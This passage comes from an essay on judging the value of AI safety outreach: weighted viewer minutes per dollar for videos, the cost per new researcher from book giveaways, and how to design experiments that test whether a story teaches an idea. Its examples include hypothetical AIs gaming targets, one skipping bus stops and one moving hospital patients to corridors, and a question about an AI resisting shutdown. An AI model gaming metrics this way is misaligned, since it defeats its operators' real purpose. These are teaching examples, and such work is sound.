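The three Qs are judgements. Q<sub>a</sub> is the importance of the audience. It is 1 for a random person, usually between 1 and 10, and perhaps a billion for a video watched only by the President of the United States. Q<sub>f</sub> is how well a minute of the video conveys something important, compared with an average minute from Robert Miles, who has long made AI safety videos. If a donor would trade four minutes of the video for one of Miles's, Q<sub>f</sub> is 0.25. Q<sub>m</sub> is how far the donor agrees with the message, from 1 for the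 message the donor most wants to spread to −1 for its opposite.

Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Chen and Abramovitch compared this with cruder ways of buying attention, such as paying people the average global income of about $6 an hour to watch. The table shows some of their figures alongside two channels where the effect of the weights is easy to see.

| Way of buying attention | Minutes per dollar before weighting | After weighting |
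|---|---|---|
| Paying people to watch | 10 | Not weighted |
| Promoting a video through YouTube advertisements | 8 | Not weighted |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | 8 | 24 |
| Robert Miles's videos | 32 | About 380 |
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips, using Abramovitch's weights | 160 | 16 |
| The same clips, using Trazzi's weights | 160 | About 160 |

Before weighting, Miles's videos are about four times as good as advertisements. Nearly all the rest of his lead comes from an audience weight of 12. In the discussion under *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, another posting of the estimate, Abramovitch explains that he asked about 50 people which AI safety video makers came to mind. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. Abramovitch found most of the respondents at a San Francisco workspace and a regular social event, and he accepts that this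 biased the sample towards people interested in AI safety. Trazzi objected that people would naturally think of Miles first because he was for years almost the only person making such videos.

Trazzi objected to the figure for his own clips, which he made with a Manifund grant of $2,000 a week. They were listed at 18 minutes of viewing per dollar because Abramovitch had estimated the viewing time instead of getting the real number. Trazzi's own data raised the result to 160. Trazzi also wanted to count only the four weeks he had been paid for, while Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks of work at the same rate, since nobody works unpaid forever. Abramovitch's approach is better, because counting only paid weeks would make any project look efficient while its maker was working unpaid.

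The weights are harder to settle. Abramovitch gave the clips an overall quality of about 0.1, arguing that short extracts from other people's podcasts convey little. Trazzi calculated about 1, partly because most of the viewing time came from clips longer than a minute. He was rating his own clips, and he had already halved his score for fidelity after another commenter called it implausible. Still, two informed people rated the same videos a factor of ten apart, which is larger than most of the differences between channels that a donor would want to measure.

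A donor using the formula may also reward a favourite message twice, because Q<sub>f</sub> includes the importance of the message and Q<sub>m</sub> includes the donor's opinion of it. Income also distorts the score because the formula subtracts it from costs, and Abramovitch acknowledges that it "somewhat breaks" the calculation. *Cognitive Revolution* has a net cost of about $250,000. If its sponsors paid another $240,000, the net cost would fall to about $10,000 and the podcast would appear 25 times as effective with the same audience. A podcast that broke even would have no score, because the formula would divide by zero.

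Lucia, another commenter, objected that the estimate measures watching, when donors want a change in the world. How much change an hour of watching produces is very uncertain. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which spent about $126,000 on its video about *AI 2027*, thinks an hour of viewing could be worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading its website.

Abramovitch didn't think his figures should change funding much, and he pointed out that they are averages, while a donor needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* nevertheless uses a similar figure, 120 viewer minutes per dollar, to justify a paid three-month programme for 20 newcomers. Mox is the workspace where Abramovitch found many of the people he asked about Miles. Channels that already have an audience are a poor guide to what beginners will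 achieve, because the list leaves out the beginners who failed in earlier years.

### The cost of one more person in the field

A donor who wants more people working on AI safety needs to know the cost per counterfactual entrant. For a book giveaway, this is

cost ÷ (copies × share of recipients who read it × share of readers who enter the field × share of those who wouldn't have entered anyway).

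If everything had gone to plan, the 2019 grant would have given students 650 copies of the novel for $28,000. The other numbers in this estimate are invented. It assumes that half the students read the novel, that 1% of those readers later enter the field, and that half of those who enter would have done so anyway. The grant then produces 650 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 1.6 extra people, at $17,200 each. The table varies the 1% and repeats the calculation for Samin's 1,500 olympiad winners, counting only the $5 for delivery because he had already printed the books.

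| Share of readers who enter the field | 2019 grant: extra entrants | 2019 grant: cost of each | Samin's sets: extra entrants | Samin's sets: cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16 | $172,000 | 0.4 | $20,000 |
| 1% | 1.6 | $17,200 | 3.8 | $2,000 |
| 5% | 8.1 | $3,400 | 19 | $400 |

The 2019 grant would have been a bargain at $3,400 a person, and the fund should then have repeated it at every science competition in the world. If the cost was $172,000 a person, the fund would probably have done better to spend the $28,000 on something else. Habryka and his critics could have agreed on every number in the calculation except the share of readers who enter, and still have disagreed as strongly as they did.

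The results of a single giveaway wouldn't settle the matter either. If the true share is 1%, the 2019 grant would still have about a 20% chance of adding nobody. If it is 0.1%, the grant would have about a 15% chance of adding at least one person, whom applicants could then cite as a success when they next seek funding. The calculation also treats all entrants as equal, although one outstanding researcher could be worth more than dozens of others, and someone the book led to build more powerful AI as fast as possible might count against the grant.

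Samin's figures look much better partly because the expensive step is over. They also suggest that he is right about follow-up. Suppose that only 0.1% of his 750 readers would enter the field without follow-up, and that paying someone $20,000 to write to them, answer questions and arrange introductions would raise this to 1%. On the same assumptions, the follow-up would add 3.4 people at about $5,900 each, less than a third of the cost of gaining one by posting more books to similar students. The 1% is invented, like the other assumptions here, but Samin's group has the email addresses it would need to test it.

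## How to test whether a story or game works

Suppose a funder has a short story written to teach readers what specification gaming is. In the story, a city scores the AI that runs its buses on how many reach the last stop on time, so the AI tells drivers to skip the other stops. Before paying for ten more stories like it, the funder wants to know whether this one teaches the idea better than an essay would. A small foundation could afford a study that answers this. Testing a long novel is harder, and testing whether a work brings people into AI safety is harder still.

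### Choosing the outcome

The funder should choose one main outcome before anyone writes a question. In this case it is comprehension, though the study can also record belief and enjoyment. If researchers measure twenty unrelated outcomes and the story affects none of them, they still have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level. They could then present that outcome as the one they had planned to test.

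The funder should also decide how large a difference would matter. If scores on a ten-question test have a standard deviation of two questions, an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations is only 0.4 of a question. A funder who wouldn't pay for so small a gain can look for a bigger difference, which takes fewer people to detect.

A funder who cares more about belief needs survey questions that leave room for answers to change. At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the people they could match across both surveys already agreed, so the share who agreed could hardly rise. Ashkinaze and colleagues used sliders from 0 to 100 in their second experiment partly to avoid this problem.

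### Questions that a sceptic can answer

A good comprehension test uses cases that the story doesn't contain. For example, a hospital rewards an AI for reducing the number of emergency patients who wait more than four hours. The AI has patients moved to beds in a corridor just before the four hours are up, because the hospital's records then count them as admitted. Readers choose the best explanation of what went wrong. The right answer is that the AI met the target without achieving the target's purpose. The wrong answers are that it broke down, that it turned against the patients, or that it had too little data.

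Some of the test cases must be failures other than specification gaming. For example, an AI trained only on summer records might underestimate how many flu patients will arrive in winter, which is an ordinary mistake. Without such cases, a reader who thinks every failure is specification gaming would get full marks. Hermione made a similar error in the number puzzle.

Researchers should test understanding first, then ask about agreement and score it separately. For example, "Why might an AI resist being switched off, according to people who worry about this?" tests understanding, while "How likely is this to happen?" measures agreement. They can check the test by giving it to a few dozen people before the study. Well-informed sceptics should score as well as well-informed people who are worried, and worried people who know little should score badly. If the informed sceptics do worse on a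 question, it is probably measuring agreement, and the researchers should rewrite it.

Researchers should also test for misconceptions that the work might cause. The statements that express these misconceptions are all false, so researchers should mix them with true ones.

| Kind of work | Statement for readers to judge |
|---|---|
| A fable about a dangerous animal | The argument that AI could be dangerous assumes that it would want to hurt people. |
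| A game in which the AI has one fixed goal | Developers write a modern AI system's goals into it by hand. |
| A strategy game with a safety budget | A company that spends enough on safety research can be sure its AI is safe. |
| A scenario about a race between countries | A powerful AI will obey whichever country builds it first. |

A story or game can improve comprehension and also spread a misconception. Readers of the bus story might do well on the hospital case but also become more likely to think that developers write an AI's goals by hand. If so, the author can add a note or change a scene, then test the story again.

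### Comparison groups and a plan

The bus study needs one group to read the story, a second to read an essay with the same content, and a third to read an unrelated story. If the story and the essay produce the same scores, the funder needs the third group to tell whether both taught the idea or neither did. A fourth group that reads nothing would show whether reading any story affects the scores, perhaps by tiring people, but this matters less to the funder's decision.

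The essay also helps because people often guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Readers can guess the subject from either the story or the essay about skipped bus stops, so guessing should affect both groups about equally. Ashkinaze and colleagues had people read an expert's story on the same subject partly for this reason.

The essay has to be a fair comparison for the story. Someone who is good at essays should write it, at about the same length as the story, and an editor who doesn't know the study's purpose should check that both make the same points. If the story's author writes a dull essay for the comparison, the story will probably do better.

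A computer should randomly assign people to the story or the essay, and the researchers should include everyone in the comparison, even people who stopped halfway. If they left out people who gave up on the story, they would be comparing its fans with a more typical group of essay readers.

Before recruiting anyone, researchers should publicly register their main outcome, questions, sample size and exclusion rules. Otherwise readers can't tell how much a later choice, such as Roussos and Dovidio's exclusion of some *SPENT* watchers, affected the results. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected their writing tool to work best on people who knew little about the subject, and they registered beforehand what score would count as "little". If they hadn't, they could have tried several cut-offs and reported the one that made the tool look best.

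Everyone should take a second test at least a month later. It should use new cases, because people may remember the answers to the old ones. The researchers can write two sets of questions of similar difficulty and give half of each group set A first and the other half set B first.

The comparison groups must take the later test too. Hormes, Rozin and colleagues (2013), in *Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last*, show why. They surveyed psychology students at the University of Pennsylvania, which had posted *The Omnivore's Dilemma* to its first-year students in 2007. The book's readers rated their commitment to the environmental movement at 4.96 out of 10 that autumn, and students from the same year group averaged 5.36 a year later. Without a comparison group, the book's effect would seem to have grown. But students who hadn't been asked to read it went from 4.09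 to 5.63 over the same period, so by then they were slightly more committed than the readers. (The two surveys reached different students, which may explain some of the change.)

### How many people to recruit

The number of people depends mostly on the size of the difference that the funder wants to detect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the difference is real. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives the number in each group as

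n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n people is √(2/n). To be significant, the difference that researchers observe has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Luck can make it smaller than the true difference, but 80% of the time it will fall short by no more than 0.84 standard errors. The true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors, and solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives the formula. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, suggested rounding 15.7 up to 16 because it is easier to remember.

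Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires 392 people in each group. Halving the effect quadruples the number required, so detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 1,568 per group. If fiction's advantage over non-fiction is only 0.07, as Oschatz and Marker estimated, each group needs 3,200.

Some people won't come back for the second test. If 30% drop out, the funder has to recruit 560 people per group to keep 392, or 1,680 for all three groups. If each person costs $12, an invented figure, the total would be about $20,000, less than the 2019 grant for printing HPMOR. A study this size probably wouldn't detect an advantage of 0.07, but it could still be useful. The margin of error would be about 0.14 either way, so if the story beat the essay by 0.03, the funder could be fairly confident that the story's real advantage was below 0.2.

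Testing people before they read can reduce the number of participants needed, because researchers can then allow for what each person already knew. If scores before and after reading have a correlation of 0.7, this roughly halves the sample, from 392 per group to 200. But an early test may reveal what the study is about, so it should come at least a week before the reading, among questions on other subjects.

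### Inviting people to read a novel

Few people will finish a 400-page novel because a researcher asks them to. Comparing people who finished it with people who didn't would be misleading, since those who finished probably liked its ideas more to begin with. Researchers can instead invite a random half of the participants to read the novel and compare everyone they invited with everyone they didn't.

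Suppose 30% of the invited people read the novel and 5% of the others read it anyway, so the invitation raises reading by 25 percentage points. If the novel changes its readers by 0.2 standard deviations, the average difference between the two groups is a quarter of that, or 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 0.25 recovers the effect on readers, but detecting a difference as small as 0.05 takes about 6,270 people per group. The World Bank's *Power Calculations 101* gives the general rule that the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference in take-up.

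| How much the invitation raises reading | Average difference between groups | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.20 | 392 |
| 75 points | 0.15 | 697 |
| 50 points | 0.10 | 1,568 |
| 25 points | 0.05 | 6,272 |
| 10 points | 0.02 | 39,200 |
| 5 points | 0.01 | 156,800 |

The table assumes that the effect on each reader stays the same however many people read. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* discusses cases where power falls less drastically. This could happen if the people who accept the invitation are the ones the novel affects most.

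BIT, a company that applies behavioural science to public policy, used this kind of design to study a Nigerian television drama with a storyline about reporting electoral corruption. Because it couldn't stop anyone from watching a broadcast, it randomly assigned more than 6,000 people to two groups and paid one to watch the series and the other to watch a different programme. Researchers testing a browser game or HPMOR couldn't keep people from finding it online either. Over the four-month trial, BIT used short quizzes to keep people involved and surveyed them by automated phone call. When BIT described the trial, it was still waiting for an academic journal to publish the results.

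Paying the second group to watch something else was sensible, because an invitation can affect people even if they ignore it. A letter offering a free novel about the dangers of AI may worry someone who never opens the book, and researchers would then mistake that worry for an effect of the novel. Berg and Zia (2017), in *Harnessing Emotional Connections to Improve Financial Decisions*, studied *Scandal!*, a South African soap opera with a storyline about debt. They invited the comparison group to watch *Muvhango*, a similar soap without the financial messages, and note that the two had similar audiences in the past. A test of a novel about AI could offer the comparison group a science fiction novel of similar length and quality on another subject.

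Getting more people to read is usually cheaper than recruiting more participants, and the right institution can get many people to read. In Hormes and colleagues' study, a university asked its new students to read a 464-page book, and 53.6% of those surveyed said they had read all or most of it, compared with 0.9% of other students. With that gap, an experiment would need only about 3.6 times as many people as one in which everyone assigned the book read it and nobody else did.

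The World Bank also suggests advertising a programme widely and then choosing randomly among applicants. A funder could recruit people who say they would like to read a long science fiction novel and randomly assign each a novel. The result would apply only to people who like such books, but they are the likely audience. Paying people to finish is riskier, because someone who reads for money and expects a quiz may learn more than an ordinary reader would.

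### Testing for rare outcomes

Hardly any readers go on to work in AI safety, so an experiment measuring that outcome would need a very large sample. Suppose a funder holds a lottery for free copies of a novel. If half the winners read it, and reading it raises the chance of entering the field from 0.5% to 1%, then 0.75% of the winners enter, compared with 0.5% of the losers. Detecting that difference would take about 15,900 winners and as many losers, while the 2019 grant was for about 650 copies.

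A lottery is more practical if the funder measures an earlier step, such as applying for an introductory course. If 15% of winners and 10% of losers apply, 700 people in each group are enough to detect the difference. Samin's group could do this with its remaining sets if more people ask for them than it can supply. But applying for a course may not lead to a career. Losers can also read HPMOR online, so the lottery would measure the effect of sending the printed books, which is smaller than the effect of reading the novel but is the right measure for somebody deciding whether to pay the postage.

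*Does the Media Matter?* (Gerber, Karlan and Bergan, 2009) describes an experiment of this sort with newspapers. Before the 2005 election for governor of Virginia, the researchers randomly gave people a free subscription to the *Washington Post*, a free subscription to the more conservative *Washington Times*, or neither. Neither paper affected what people knew or the opinions they stated, but receiving either one made them more likely to support the Democratic candidate. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports in *Effet des médias sur le comportement électoral et les opinions politiques, États-Unis* that the trial covered 3,347 households and that the increase was 7.2 percentage points. If the researchers had tested only the *Post*, they could easily have attributed the increase to its politics. The result is also a reason to ask about actions, because a survey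 of opinions alone would have missed the effect.

Staggered release suits a work that everyone will eventually get. A funder could choose half of 100 schools at random to receive a classroom game this year, send it to the rest next year, and compare the two halves before the second half gets it. But pupils at the same school resemble one another, so, as J-PAL explains, randomising by group generally requires a larger sample. If each school tests 30 pupils and the correlation between pupils at the same school is 0.1, the study needs 3.9 times as many pupils (1 + 29 × 0.1). For an effect of 0.2, that is about 1,530 pupils from 51 schools in each half. Pupils may also share the game with friends at other schools. Once every school has the game, there is no comparison group left, which is a serious problem if the outcome is a career that begins ten years later.

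If the order isn't random, differences between places or years can look like an effect of the work. Hormes and colleagues compared the first-year students of 2007, who had received the book, with those of 2008, who hadn't. The 2007 students' trust in large corporations was lower by 1.9 points out of 10. But trust was also lower in 2007 among older students who hadn't been asked to read the book, so most of that gap probably had another cause.

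Tracked links are the cheapest method. Each printed copy of a book or version of a game can carry its own web address, so the funder can count how many people follow it to a course or careers page. This count misses anyone who puts the book down and searches for the subject a year later, and it includes people who would have found the page anyway. A browser game can partly fix this by randomly showing players different endings, such as one that explains the real research and one that doesn't. Comparing how many players follow the link from each would show which ending works better, but not whether the game itself leads people to the page who wouldn't have found it otherwise.

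Surveying people who received a book gives more detail, but many don't reply. *tiktok dgb giveaway results* describes a giveaway of *Doing Good Better*, advertised on TikTok, in which 359 people requested a copy. Of these, 192 agreed to a later survey, but only 58 answered it, even though it had just two questions and paid $10. Thirty-five had read at least some of the book, and four said they had become more involved in effective altruism. The organisers estimated from these answers that 216 recipients had read some of the book and 25 had become more involved. The true figures are probably lower, since people who had never opened the book had less reason to reply.

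A follow-up can be informative even if it finds that no one entered the field. If researchers trace all 650 people who were given a book and none has entered the field, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at 3 ÷ 650, or about 0.5%. If half of those people read the book, the rate among readers is probably below 1%. This works only if the researchers trace nearly everyone, since the people who never replied might include the few who entered the field.

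Of these methods, only interviews let researchers ask people directly what would have happened without the book. In the TikTok survey, some people volunteered that they already knew about 80,000 Hours or were already considering a career change. The organisers concluded that the book hadn't caused a large change in anyone's life. An interviewer can learn more by asking for a dated history before mentioning any particular work, because people asked how they found a community tend to give memorable answers. Good questions include who they already knew in the field, what else they were reading that year, and what they would have done if the course or job had turned them down. A second researcher who doesn't know which work the study is about can then judge from the transcript how likely each person was to enter the field anyway.

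People can only guess whether they would have come to AI safety without a particular story or game. Someone who discovered the subject through a novel at 17 can't know whether a friend would have mentioned it at 19. But interviews can identify the clearest cases, such as a person who had applied for a job in the field before opening the book.
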